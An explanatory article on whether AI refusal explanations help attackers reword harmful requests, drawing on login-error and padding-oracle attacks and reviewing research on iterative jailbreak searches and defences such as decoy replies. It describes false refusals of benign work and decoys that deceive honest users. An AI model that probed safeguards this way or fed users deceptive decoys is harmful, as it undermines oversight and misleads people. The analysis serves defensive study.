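# Refusal explanations and the circumvention of AI safeguards

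## What can a refusal give away?

A refusal explanation is the reason an AI system gives for declining all or part of a request. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude decline to help with weapons, fraud, malicious software and many other things, and they also decline some harmless requests that resemble those. Safeguards are the measures that keep a system from giving harmful help. The simplest way to get around them is to reword the request and send it again. This makes the explanation awkward for a developer to write, because a sentence that helps an honest user clear up a misunderstanding may also help someone else reword a harmful request.

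### How a system comes to decline a request

Sometimes the language model itself declines, because developers have trained it with examples and rewards to turn down certain requests in its own words. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes the traditional form of this training, in which the model judges the intent behind a request and then either complies or refuses. For GPT-5, OpenAI graded the answer instead. The reward fell with the severity of any unsafe content and rose with helpfulness, so the model learned to give the harmless part of an answer and leave out the rest. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on making refusals more constructive, describes a wider shift in training research away from bare refusals and towards replies that contain explanations and safer alternatives. Such replies are longer than bare refusals, so they leave more room for disclosure.

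The other layer is a classifier, a separate model that labels a request or an answer as allowed or not allowed. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service runs both the user's prompt and the model's reply through a set of classifiers. Anthropic explains in a help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, that its classifiers check every request and everything else the model takes in, including stored memory, search results and files. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a classifier.

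The layer that refuses matters because it determines where the reason comes from. According to Anthropic's developer page *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier refusal reaches the developer's software as a coded stop signal, usually with a category and a one-line explanation, while a refusal by the model arrives as ordinary text. Anthropic fixes the categories in advance, but the model writes a new reason each time. That reason can therefore be far more specific, and nobody has checked beforehand what it discloses. It also may not be the true cause of the refusal.

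In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. The model declined in its own text in 77% of cases. In another 2%, a safety filter blocked the exchange, which the researchers call "in some ways a maximally bare refusal". Among the text refusals, 70% appealed to ethics, harm or the law, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the developer's policy and 1% claimed inability. The models differed a lot. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its own. The percentages are approximate because an AI judge labelled the refusals, though it matched the human verdict about the reason in 72 of 77 test refusals. A reason that appeals to harm will often name the harm, so many models probably already disclose something like a category, whether or not their developers planned it.

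### Five levels of disclosure

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a fake security notice from a bank, saying it is for training staff to recognise fraud. The request is plausible, since people who teach fraud awareness need realistic examples, but a fraudster could send the same request word for word. *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, OpenAI's announcement of the GPT-5 training method, gives a similar example, in which a question about the energy needed to ignite a firework display could come from someone planning a holiday show or from someone building explosives.

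Suppose also that the system declines the bank request because it names a real bank. The reply could disclose any of the following.

| What the reply discloses | How it might read |
|---|---|
| That the system blocked the request | "I can't help with this." |
| The category of harm | "I can't help with this because it could enable fraud." |
| The rule | "I don't write messages that pose as a real company." |
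| The element | "The obstacle is the name of the real bank." |
| The change that would make the request acceptable | "Give me an invented bank and I'll write the notice." |

A category-level reason names only the kind of harm. A more specific reason states the rule, with or without its threshold, the exact point at which the rule starts to apply. An element-level reason is more specific still, and names the word, detail or step that caused the refusal.

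In the bank case, the last two rows are almost equivalent, because anyone who learns that the name is the obstacle will think of changing it. In other cases they differ. Some requests have no acceptable version, so the system can name the element and still have no change to suggest. It can also suggest something else without naming the element, such as a checklist of warning signs in place of the notice. Such alternatives are common. In Li and colleagues' data, 55% of refusals offered another topic or task, and 39% actually supplied some substitute help. A substitute shows the user one thing the system permits, which may be far from the original request.

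Commercial systems differ in how much their refusals reveal, and Anthropic's have come to reveal more. In September 2025 Anthropic told developers that classifier refusals came with no message and that they would have to write their own. By 2026 these refusals included a category and an explanation such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." A sample in Anthropic's June 2026 billing guide attributed the block to the company's Usage Policy without quoting the rule. Some refusals still leave both the category and explanation fields empty because they match no named category.

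According to Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, the developer receives the category, a severity grade from "safe" to "high", and an indication of whether the filter acted, with separate results for the prompt and the answer. In the sample configuration, the filter blocks medium and high severity and lets low severity through. The developer can therefore see roughly how far a text was from the threshold and whether the problem was in the prompt or the answer, but not which words caused it. When a model reproduces code from a public repository, the annotation can also cite the repository and its licence.

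All these details go first to the application's developer, who decides how much the user sees. For the same block, one user may see only an apology while another sees a category with a grade.

### The boundary and the hazard

If the model explains that it refused because the notice names a real bank, the trainer can easily substitute an invented one and get a notice that teaches staff just as well. The same explanation is equally true and useful for a fraudster, who can make the same substitution and get a finished notice that lacks only a real bank's name.

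The fraudster has learned from the sentence what the safeguard blocks and what it lets through, but nothing new about fraud. Someone who asked for a notice in a real bank's name already knew that the name mattered.

A refusal can reveal information about the hazard, meaning which part of a dangerous activity matters, while revealing very little about the safeguard. Suppose a user asks about a dangerous laboratory process. The system refuses to discuss the subject at all, but adds that one particular stage makes the process dangerous. Rewording the question won't help the user, because the block covers the entire topic, but the user now knows which stage to read about elsewhere. If the system had blocked only questions about that stage and named it as the reason, the reply would have revealed information about both the hazard and the safeguard.

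Anthropic's documentation happens to follow this line. One of its classifiers blocks requests for the model's internal reasoning, which competitors could use to train their own models. For these refusals, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the kinds of wording that usually cause the block and suggests what to ask for instead, so it discloses both the element that triggers a refusal and the change that would avoid it. For biology and cybersecurity, it gives only the category and an example or two, such as malware or dangerous lab methods. One possible reason is that telling a developer which field of a form set off the reasoning classifier reveals nothing that could hurt a third party, whereas in biology the element may itself be the hazard.

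Documentation of this kind can also reduce what an attacker gains from any single explanation. An explanation adds less to a plain refusal if the same facts are already public, or if the refusal alone was informative enough. A system that refuses without explaining can still be what computer security calls an oracle, a system whose replies to chosen inputs reveal something it was meant to keep secret.

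### Who reads the refusal

The honest user has met a false refusal, which is a refusal of an acceptable request. Classifiers are known to produce these. Anthropic warns developers that benign security work, beneficial life-science work and ordinary machine-learning work can all trigger its classifiers. The user may not know what went wrong, particularly if the cause was a line in an old training file uploaded with the request. An explanation can help this user find and fix the misunderstanding.

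A casual user tries another wording, perhaps two or three, and then gives up. The motive may be curiosity, irritation or a mild wish for something the system should not provide. Rewording alone does not show a user's intent, since Anthropic advises users to edit a blocked message and try again. Li and colleagues suggest that the reason given for a refusal may affect whether people change their behaviour, lose trust in the model or rephrase the request, but they studied the text of refusals, not how people react to them.

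A determined attacker has time, often has software, and can run an iterative search, revising each attempt in light of the last reply. Anthropic charges for refusals that arrive before any output when a request concerns biology or frontier model development or asks for internal reasoning, and says the purpose is to disrupt attempts to circumvent its safeguards at scale. The charge is small for someone who triggers a classifier once but adds up for someone who does so thousands of times. As of September 2026, Anthropic applies it only where it measures few false refusals, and does not charge for cybersecurity refusals unless the model has already begun to answer.

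A single message often doesn't reveal which of these people sent it. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) paired identical questions with either a benign or a malicious motive. A request for classic jokes, for example, might come from a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or from someone looking for material to turn against a group. The 480 participants took on assigned motives and gave 3,840 ratings of the replies. The motive made almost no difference to the ratings, which depended most on whether the reply matched what the participant had expected.

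Of the ways to withhold an answer, participants preferred partial compliance, which is a general reply without usable detail. It cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. As Zheng and colleagues define it, such a reply does not include a statement that the system is refusing, so it openly discloses less than even the first row of the table above. The participants were playing roles, and their ratings are evidence of how refusals feel but weak evidence of what a real fraudster would do next.

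### Three positions on how much to disclose

The case for saying little is that if the system cannot tell the trainer from the fraudster, any detail it gives one is also available to the other. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, argue that even standard refusals inadvertently help attackers who revise their attempts. People who hold this view tend to favour a uniform refusal, the same reply to every blocked request. This gives attackers less information, at some inconvenience to honest users.

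Those who favour explaining refusals point out that a false refusal is the system's mistake and that the user is usually best placed to correct it. The trainer can solve the problem in one message if told about the bank's name, but without an explanation may give up or start guessing at wordings in a way that looks much like an attack. Supporters also appeal to accountability, arguing that people should be able to learn the rules that a widely used system applies to them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, adopts this principle in general terms.

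The compromise is to give only the category of concern, such as fraud. The trainer then knows which suspicion to answer and can add context, ask for something different or report an error. The fraudster is told only the category, which was obvious from the start, and not that the bank's name triggered the refusal. Where a classifier made the decision, giving this reason also takes little extra work, because the classifier's output often already includes the category.

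## What have error messages taught computer security?

Some login pages show "no such user" for an unknown name and "wrong password" for a known one. Anyone with a list of email addresses can try each one on such a page with a made-up password and keep those that produce the second error. Security specialists call this account enumeration. It can do harm by itself, since people may not want others to know that they have an account with a debt adviser or a dating site. It also makes passwords easier to guess. For this reason, *Testing for Account Enumeration and Guessable User Account*, published by the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), has testers collect valid names before they try passwords.

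Suppose an attacker has 1,000 addresses, ten of which have accounts, and a list of 1,000 common passwords. If every failed login produces the same error message, the attacker has to try every pair, which takes a million attempts. If the message distinguishes an unknown address from a wrong password, the attacker can find the ten accounts in 1,000 attempts and test every password on them in 10,000 more. Confirming which addresses have accounts removes about 99% of the work, even though it reveals no passwords.

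The standard advice is to return the same message for every failure. OWASP's *Authentication Cheat Sheet* rules out "Login failed, invalid user ID" and recommends "Login failed; Invalid user ID or password", even when the cause is a locked account. For a forgotten password, the page should say that a reset link will be sent if the address is in the database, so that only the owner of the mailbox learns whether it is.

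Not everyone follows this advice. In *Security problem*, a bug report on the blogging software WordPress, d0rkpress complained that the login page showed different errors for an unknown name and a wrong password, and cited OWASP's list of bad examples. The developers closed the report as a duplicate. OWASP admits that generic messages confuse legitimate users, some of whom will give up after several tries. It lets the site's owner weigh this against how critical the application is.

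### Guessing a secret one piece at a time

Encryption software had the same weakness, with worse consequences. Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS #1* (1998) showed that a server's error messages could be enough to decrypt a message without the key. With RSA, anyone can encrypt with a public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. Under PKCS #1, before encrypting, the sender places the message in a block after two fixed bytes, random filler and a zero byte that marks where the message starts. The server checks this format after decrypting. Servers running SSL, the forerunner of the TLS protocol that now protects web traffic, returned an error if the check failed.

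Bleichenbacher's attack needed only that one bit, pass or fail. RSA allows anyone to multiply a hidden message by a chosen number without decrypting it. An attacker who has recorded an encrypted message can send the server many encrypted multiples of the original. Whenever one passes the check, the attacker knows that the product starts with the two fixed bytes and so lies within a narrow range. Each success rules out more candidates for the original message, until only one remains.

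He estimated that this would take about a million attempts for a 1,024-bit key, and in his tests it took between 300,000 and 2 million. By his formula, the first three successes together take about 1.1 million attempts, because a random block passes the check about once in 360,000 attempts. After that, the attacker knows enough to choose multiples that pass about one time in eleven, and the rest of the search takes about 11,000 attempts.

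Four years later, Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (2002) described a similar leak in block ciphers, which use a shared key to encrypt data in fixed-size blocks. Messages rarely fill their last block exactly, so the sender adds padding. Under a common rule, a message one byte short gets one byte with the value 1, a message two bytes short gets two bytes with the value 2, and so on. The receiver decrypts the text, checks that it ends in one of these patterns and removes the padding. A server that reveals whether this check succeeded is called a padding oracle.

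The attack works because, in cipher block chaining (CBC), the receiver combines each decrypted block with the encrypted block before it. Altering a byte of that earlier block changes the matching byte of the decrypted text in a predictable way, even if the attacker doesn't know what that byte was. The attacker varies the last byte of the earlier block until the padding error disappears. The last decrypted byte is then almost certainly 1, and the attacker can work out its original value from the alteration that produced it. The attacker then repeats this for the next byte to the left, without ever learning the key.

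A byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker needs at most 256 guesses to find each byte, and half that on average. A 16-byte block therefore takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, plus a few checks on the last byte to rule out coincidences. Guessing the whole block at once would mean searching 256^16, or 2^128, possibilities, a number with 39 digits. As with the login page, the attacker needs far fewer guesses because each part is confirmed separately, so the sizes of the sixteen searches are added rather than multiplied. Vaudenay calculated an average of 1,024 guesses for the 8-byte blocks in his example.

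These figures hold only if the server keeps answering. TLS treated bad padding as a fatal error and ended the session, so the attacker had a single guess, with a 1 in 256 chance of getting the last byte and a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting the last two. Vaudenay called this a "bomb oracle" because a wrong guess destroys it. WTLS, a version of the protocol for mobile phones, usually sent a warning and kept the session open, because setting up a new one was difficult for phones of the time. Both protocols leaked the same information, but WTLS was much easier to exploit.

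### When every message is the same

The obvious fix was to send the same error for every failure. Bleichenbacher had already warned against error messages that reveal where a check failed. He also reported that a colleague, Hal Finney, had examined three SSL servers. One checked only the format. Another made all the required checks but returned different alerts for different failures, so the attack still worked. Only the third made all the checks and sent alerts that didn't reveal which one had failed.

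But an outsider can observe more than the message. In IPSEC, another encryption protocol, the receiver silently discards a badly padded message and logs the error. Vaudenay thought it reasonable to assume that an attacker could use the silence as a signal. OWASP describes a similar problem with login pages. If the software processes the password only when the user exists, the same error arrives sooner when the user doesn't exist. The numerical status code sent with a web page can also differ while the visible text stays the same.

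The designers of TLS tried to prevent timing leaks. A TLS sender first attached an authentication code, a keyed checksum that exposes tampering, then padded and encrypted the message, so the receiver had to process the padding before it could check for tampering. Versions 1.1 and 1.2 recommended verifying the authentication code even when the padding was bad, so that a quick rejection wouldn't reveal the bad padding. But verification took slightly longer for longer texts. In a passage of the standard quoted in Red Hat's *The Marvin Attack*, the designers acknowledged that this left "a small timing channel" but considered it too small to exploit. Packt's *Lucky 13*, a textbook chapter, traces the next attack to the recommendation.

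In *Lucky Thirteen* (2013), AlFardan and Paterson recovered encrypted text from differences in decryption time. ImperialViolet's blog post *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013) describes their work as another way to carry out Vaudenay's attack. The practical danger is less clear. Cryptography Engineering's blog post *Attack of the week* (2013) called the attack "borderline practical" against the Datagram TLS variant and more theoretical against ordinary TLS.

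The TLS countermeasure to Bleichenbacher's attack was more elaborate. A server that receives a malformed message is supposed to substitute a random secret and continue, so that the connection fails later and in the same way whatever was wrong with the message. Böck, Somorovsky and Young (2017), in *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)*, tested whether servers did this. They sent each server one correct message and four that were wrong in different ways, and counted the server as safe only if it responded identically to all five.

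Böck and colleagues found vulnerable servers on 27 of the 100 most popular domains, including Facebook's and PayPal's, and according to their website, *The ROBOT Attack*, they signed a test message with Facebook's private key. Some servers leaked information even though they sent the prescribed alert. The researchers could tell good messages from bad by whether a server reset the connection, let it time out or sent the same alert twice. In certain configurations, one manufacturer's device closed the connection immediately after a bad message but waited for more data after a good one.

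Researchers at Red Hat, a software company, later found that many programs previously thought immune still leaked information through timing, and the researchers' list of security notices extends into 2025. In one case, the delay came from code that chose which error message to print in debugging mode. The researchers report measuring differences of a few processor cycles from several kilometres away, and argue that a smaller difference only means the attacker needs more observations.

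Böck and colleagues point out that web servers often share keys, so an attacker can use a leaky server to decrypt traffic intended for a server with no leak.

The more reliable repairs changed the design. Vaudenay recommended that the receiver check for tampering before looking at the padding. Black and Urtubia, in *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes* (2002), argued for authenticated encryption, which combines secrecy with protection against tampering. An altered message then fails the tampering check before its padding is examined, so there is no padding result to leak. TLS 1.3 dropped both vulnerable modes after earlier versions had accumulated increasingly complex workarounds. Böck and colleagues had already advised server owners to switch off RSA encryption, which by then was used in only about one percent of connections at Cloudflare, a large network operator.

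### Kerckhoffs's principle and security through obscurity

In 1883 the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains everything about it except the key. Many people have to know how a cipher works, and an enemy can get hold of their equipment. A key is short, few people need to hold it, and they can replace it in minutes if it leaks, but replacing the whole system could take years. Publishing the design also lets outsiders find mistakes before an enemy does.

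Violating this principle is called security through obscurity, which is protection that works only while nobody knows how it works. The usual objection is that designers who rely on it tend to overestimate how long the secret will last and have no other defense when it gets out.

Uniform error messages were meant to stop padding attacks from revealing the content of private messages. This differs from security through obscurity, because the padding rules were in published standards and every attacker knew them. The cipher was supposed to protect the messages even from someone who understood its design completely. A cryptographer can therefore insist on both an open design and uniform error messages. People who apply these lessons to AI often take only one of them, and which one largely determines whether they favour disclosure or secrecy.

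Hiding which usernames exist comes closer to obscurity, because usernames aren't very secret. OWASP says that sites should let people use their email addresses as usernames, and many strangers know those addresses. The password keeps intruders out. Concealing usernames still makes an attack harder, and the usual reply to the objection is that secrecy can be worthwhile as one layer of defense among several, provided that the system doesn't depend on it. OWASP reasons similarly about CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to separate people from software. It recommends them to make guessing slower and more expensive, while acknowledging that attackers can automate the solutions or pay others to solve them.

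The value of requiring more attempts depends on what other defenses are in place. If attempts are free and nobody is watching, needing ten times as many barely hinders an attacker with a script. It hinders them more if each attempt costs money or is logged. Red Hat notes that the attack it describes takes tens of thousands of connections per decryption even in the best case for the attacker, so a server's owner can look for them in the logs.

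### How far the comparison carries over to AI refusals

The attacker in the padding case wants to recover one particular encrypted message and knows when it is complete. Someone trying to get past an AI safeguard wants any version of a request that gets useful help with something harmful. The count of 4,096 guesses has no equivalent here. The attacker may succeed sooner if many wordings work, or make no progress if none do or if the model's answers vary and several parts of the request matter together.

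AI safeguards also have no key that developers can change once attackers learn it. If an attacker discovers that a chatbot declines to write notices in the name of a real bank, the developer can't switch to a different rule, because impersonating a bank is still what makes the notice harmful. The developer can retrain a classifier, but the new version has to block roughly the same things. Anyone can also find the boundary by trying requests, since a system that helps with acceptable requests necessarily shows which ones it accepts. This is true even of an image filter with a secret list of blocked concepts. The equivalent of TLS continuing with a random secret would be a fake answer that looks like real help, and an honest user who received one by mistake might act on it.

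Developers can still use Kerckhoffs's principle as a test by asking what a safeguard would stop if everyone knew the rule. A filter that only looks for certain words would stop very little, because anyone who knew the list could avoid them. A classifier that recognises a dangerous procedure however the user describes it would lose much less of its effectiveness. The bank rule falls in between, since a fraudster who knows it can get everything except the name. Secrecy protects a safeguard's mistakes and shortcuts more than its rule, so it matters most where the safeguard is weakest.

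The lesson about detailed errors applies more directly. Suppose a request has five details, each with four possible versions, and the system accepts only one combination. Without reasons, an attacker may have to try up to 4^5 = 1,024 combinations. If each refusal correctly identifies one wrong detail, the attacker can fix the details one at a time and succeed in at most 16 attempts, since each detail has only three wrong versions. An element-level reason can therefore have the same effect as a padding error. A category-level reason such as "fraud" doesn't, because it is the same whichever detail is wrong. The example exaggerates the effect, since real requests don't divide so neatly and stated reasons can be wrong.

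A developer who decides to say less in refusals would also have to consider what the rest of the system reveals. Anthropic's classifier refusals and the model's own reach the developer in different forms, so identical wording would not conceal which layer had acted. The bill could also help identify the category of a refusal, because Anthropic charges for some categories and not for others. If two applications use the same model and classifier but disclose different amounts, an attacker can test requests on the one that discloses more and use the results on the other. Shorter refusals can still be useful, but their wording is a poor measure of how much they reveal.

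The comparison is weakest on inconvenience to honest users. A uniform TLS alert inconveniences almost nobody, because properly working software rarely sends a malformed message and no person has to interpret the error. A person who mistypes a password sees a vague message but has only two things to check, and can request a reset link if neither works. An unexplained false refusal leaves the user with many more possibilities. The fraud trainer whose request for a bank notice fails can't tell whether the problem is the bank's name, the word "fraud", a line in an uploaded file or the whole subject, or whether anything is wrong with the request at all.

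Where a generic message is impractical, OWASP advises sites to keep the specific one and make large-scale guessing harder, for instance with a CAPTCHA or a limit on attempts. The AI equivalent would be to explain the refusal but restrict how often one account can try again. But OWASP warns that attackers can deliberately lock other people out of their accounts by entering wrong passwords, and suggests delays that start at about a second and double after each failure. An AI user who has just received a helpful explanation will want to try again, so delays that start short would suit this case better than ending the session after a single refusal.

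## Does a plain "no" already guide the next attempt?

Vaudenay's padding attack needed only a pass or a fail from each attempt. A chatbot that replies only "I can't help with this" reveals the same information, since the sender learns that one wording failed and can try another. In an iterative search, the attacker repeatedly sends a request, reads the reply and revises the request. People can do this by hand, but most of the research concerns software in which one language model writes the requests and another judges whether each reply contains what the attacker wanted. The search stops when the second model classifies a reply as a success or the attempts run out.

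### How much one reply can reveal

Information theory uses bits to measure how much a reply reveals. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. A reply that can take k values carries at most log2(k) bits, so a bare yes or no carries at most 1 bit, and a reply that names one of 16 elements carries at most 4.

Suppose the fraud trainer's request for a bank notice has 16 removable elements, such as the bank's name, a deadline and a link, and exactly one of them triggers the block. The system doesn't say which. The trainer removes eight elements and resends the request. If it passes, the trigger was among the eight removed, and if it is blocked, the trigger is among the eight that remain. Repeating this leaves four candidates, then two, then one, so the trainer finds the trigger in four tests using only yes-or-no replies. No strategy can guarantee fewer, because identifying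 one of 16 possibilities takes 4 bits and each reply supplies at most one.

An element-level reason reveals the trigger in one test, which can be the original request. How much a category-level reason helps depends on how the elements are grouped. A category that contains all 16 elements doesn't narrow the search, but if they are split evenly into four categories, the first refusal leaves four candidates, and two more tests find the trigger.

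In this example, an element-level reason saves at most four tests compared with a refusal alone, and a script can run those in seconds. Someone who doesn't think of halving the list and removes one element at a time needs about eight tests on average and up to 15, so the reason saves them more work. Honest users probably do this more often than attack software does, so here the explanation may help the trainer more than the fraudster.

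In the earlier example with five details, by contrast, reasons cut the search from as many as 1,024 attempts to 16. A yes-or-no reply carries a full bit of information only if both answers are equally likely. With one acceptable combination in 1,024, the attacker expects a refusal almost every time, so the first reply carries only about 0.01 bits on average. Explanations therefore help an attacker most when nearly every variation fails.

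The count of four tests also holds only if there is a single trigger and the replies are consistent. With two independent triggers, there are 120 possible pairs, so finding both takes at least seven yes-or-no tests. If the system gives the wrong answer one time in ten, each reply provides at most about half a bit of information, and the search takes roughly twice as many tests.

### Replies that show how close the boundary is

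A similar search can find a threshold. Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, gives the example of a fraud filter that scores transactions from 0 to 1 and accepts those below a secret value. Someone who can choose which scores to test, and who learns only whether each transaction is accepted, can find that value to within a thousandth in ten attempts by halving the range each time.

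Suppose the filter can also reply "review needed". Using this reply for transactions near the threshold stops people who already know the threshold from getting a transaction approved just below it. But people who don't know the threshold learn from the reply that they are close. This can matter a lot when the filter uses many features, but it hardly matters with a single score, since accept and reject already allow a fast search. In Gaikwad's worst case, cutting the attacker's error from 1% to 0.1% takes about ten times as many queries if reviews are random, but only about 1.5 times as many if they cluster near the boundary.

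Gaikwad also tested a more informative reply on seven classification tasks, giving the attacker each label along with the nearest input that would have got the opposite label. The attacker then needed up to 200 times fewer queries to reconstruct the boundary than with a published method that used labels alone. This reply is the closest equivalent to a refusal that tells the user what change would make the request acceptable. However, these classifiers worked on fixed sets of features, and a chatbot user has no simple measure of which acceptable request is "nearest".

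In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues showed that someone can approximate a hidden model by querying it repeatedly, even when it returns only the predicted class, as *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) recounts.

### Counting the attempts against language models

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measured how the effort an attacker needs changes with what each reply reveals. They ran automated attacks on seven language models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, and varied what the attacker could see. Depending on the attack, the goal was to obtain harmful answers, the model's hidden instructions, or text that the researchers had tried to make the model forget.

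When attackers saw only the model's answer, they needed about a thousand queries to succeed. Also showing them the model's numerical scores for possible words cut this to about a hundred, and showing its reasoning cut it to a few dozen. For attackers that revised their requests based on the replies, doubling the information per reply roughly halved the number of queries. Attackers that kept paraphrasing their requests without using the replies needed far more queries, and the number didn't follow this pattern.

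Kaneko and Baldwin also offer a formula for the minimum number of queries, log2(1/ε)/I, where ε is the acceptable chance of error and I is the number of bits each reply reveals about the attacker's target. For a 1% chance of error and 0.01 bits per reply, it gives about 660 queries. The formula is not a strict minimum, because a reply that settled a yes-or-no question would reveal one bit and end the search after one query, while the formula gives seven. The measured pattern is therefore better evidence than the formula.

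None of these experiments varied the reason given for a refusal. A one-line reason probably reveals less than a model's full reasoning, which can run to pages and may discuss the safeguard itself, but the results don't show how much less.

### Five steps against an input filter

Zhao and colleagues at Columbia University studied refusals more directly. In the February 2026 version of their paper, they report an automated attack's cumulative success rates against a filter that refused requests it classified as malicious, based on 100 randomly sampled attacks.

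| Step | Attacks that had succeeded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 5 | 100% |

They conclude that accurate early refusals guided the attacker towards requests that eventually passed. But the table counts only attacks that eventually succeeded, so the success rate had to reach 100%. It doesn't show how often the filter stopped an attack completely.

The timing of the successes is more informative than the total. An attacker that learned nothing and had the same small chance at every step would also reach 100% in a table like this, with about 20% of the successes at each of the five steps. The actual successes came later, with 44 of the 100 at step four. This fits an attacker that learns as it goes, but also one whose requests become more elaborate with each attempt regardless of the replies. The researchers couldn't separate the two because they had no comparison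 group that received, for example, blank replies instead of refusals.

Kaneko and Baldwin's paraphrasing attackers come closer to such a group because they ignored the information in the replies. But they also used a different rewriting method, so feedback may not explain the whole gap.

### Answering with a decoy

If a refusal helps the attacker, the developer could avoid sending one. ProAct, a defence built by Zhao and colleagues, replaces refusals with harmless text made to look like compliance. When it detects a refusal, a second model receives a short summary of the request and writes a decoy, such as a meaningless string of characters presented as coded instructions. A third model judges whether the decoy looks like real harmful help, and the second model revises it in response to criticism until it passes or the attempts run out. The attacker's own judge then scores the decoy as a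 successful attack, which ends the search.

An ordinary filter has to catch every dangerous version of a request, but ProAct may need to catch only one if the attacker believes the decoy and stops trying.

Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on six models with four attack programs and four sets of harmful tasks. The attacks' average success rate fell from 86% to 25% on a small Qwen model and from 19% to 8% on GPT-5-mini. Success fell below 5% in half of the 96 combinations, but some attacks remained effective. One program that carries out its attack over a whole conversation still succeeded on 80% of one set of tasks against a larger Qwen model, down from 95%.

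ProAct cut that program's success against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS from 89% to 11% on a sample of 100 tasks, but only to 30% on the full set of 3,817.

Zhao and colleagues attribute an average of 69% of the successful defences to deception, in which the attacker's judge mistook a decoy for a successful attack. In the rest, the attack failed without that mistake. However, a simple average of the 24 rates they list is about 74%. The rates range from 29% to 95%, depending mostly on the attack program.

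The researchers also added ProAct to an input filter that normally sent refusals. Across eight tests on GPT-4.1-mini, attackers' average success rate fell from 61% with the filter alone to 25% with decoys. This drop is better evidence than the five-step table that the reply affects an attacker's success. But the decoys both remove a true "no" and add a false "yes". A uniform refusal does neither, so the result can't show what a developer would gain by removing explanations.

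The tests also favoured the decoys because GPT-4.1-mini was, by default, both the judge inside the attack software and the judge that ProAct used to improve its decoys. Zhao and colleagues also checked a sample of decoys with GPT-5, which gave them an average of 4.5 out of 5 for compliance, so the deception isn't limited to one judge. They didn't test an attacker who knows about the trick. Such an attacker could keep searching after an apparent success, or have a person check the result. A person would soon see that a string of symbols wasn't a usable bank notice.

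In *HoneyTrap*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a slower form of deception that delays suspected attackers and gives them vague or misleading answers over several turns. They report that it reduced attack success by an average of 69% compared with other defences, and that it remained effective against an attacker adapted to it. The tests used older models, such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a dataset of 100 hostile and 100 harmless conversations. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) describes a defence that uses harmless decoys partly as a test, offering something that seems dangerous to see whether the user pursues it. This at least gives the system more evidence of intent than a single message does.

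### What decoys cost honest users

The first objection to decoys is that the system lies by presenting a refusal as an answer. A refusal without a reason withholds information, but the user at least knows the system has declined. Once people know a chatbot uses decoys, they have some reason to doubt its real answers too, particularly on sensitive subjects where they may be unable to check them.

Computer security has long used honeypots, decoy systems set up to attract intruders. Developers might argue that deceiving an attacker is no worse in a chatbot. The comparison is strongest when only an intruder would come across the decoy. But ProAct sends a decoy whenever the model refuses, so honest people whose requests are refused receive one too.

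Suppose the fraud trainer's request is one of those wrongly refused. Instead of saying "I can't help with this", the chatbot claims that its reply contains the finished notice in code. The trainer may spend an hour trying to decode it, or conclude that the chatbot is broken. A more convincing decoy would be worse, because the trainer might use it in a class. The trainer also has no reason to add context or report an error, because nothing shows that the request was refused.

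Zhao and colleagues say that ProAct doesn't reduce usefulness, citing a test of how well models follow instructions about things like length and format. Scores were identical with and without the defence. But ProAct sends a decoy only when a model refuses, and the test's ordinary, acceptable requests should cause few refusals or none. Measuring how much ProAct harms people like the trainer would require testing it on harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake.

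Such users may be a small share of the total. Cunningham et al. (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that their classifier system refused 0.05% of real traffic, though that figure doesn't show how many refusals were mistaken. At that rate, a service with ten million requests a day would still refuse 5,000 of them, and under ProAct each of those requests would get a fake answer.

### Learning from repeated attempts

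A developer can also make a refusal less useful for planning the next attempt while keeping it honest. Halving the list of 16 elements works only if the system keeps applying the same rule. In *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025) built a defence that changes as attempts arrive.

In this defence, a small separate model rewrites each request before the main model sees it. The researchers first trained the rewriter to turn disguised harmful requests back into their plain versions. They then rewarded it for rewrites that led the main model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones well. During use, the defence treats any request the main model refuses as harmful and adjusts the rewriter so that close variations are more likely to be refused. In the experiments, these updates came every five inputs.

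An attack sends many similar requests in a row, which could push the rewriter too far in one direction. The researchers therefore weakened updates that resembled earlier ones and mixed in examples from the original training. When they didn't weaken similar updates, attacks on Llama 3 succeeded about 11 percentage points more often.

The table shows the range of success rates across the attack programs, as judged by a safety classifier called Llama Guard.

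| Model under attack | No defence | Rewriter that doesn't learn in use | Rewriter that learns in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 62–73% | 40–47% | 23–33% |
| OLMo 2 | 78–90% | 48–58% | 32–38% |
| Llama 3 | 91–99% | 45–62% | 30–36% |

The last two columns matter most because they separate the effect of learning during the attack from that of rewriting. Learning helped against every program, including those whose requests the researchers had left out of the earlier training. Still, roughly a quarter to a third of the attacks got through, and Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that new methods might do better.

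On harmless tasks, the researchers measured how well the main model predicted a good reference answer, using a score where lower is better. GPT-4o mini scored 6.8 without a defence, 5.7 with the fixed rewriter and 5.9 with the rewriter that kept learning, so continued learning slightly reduced the improvement.

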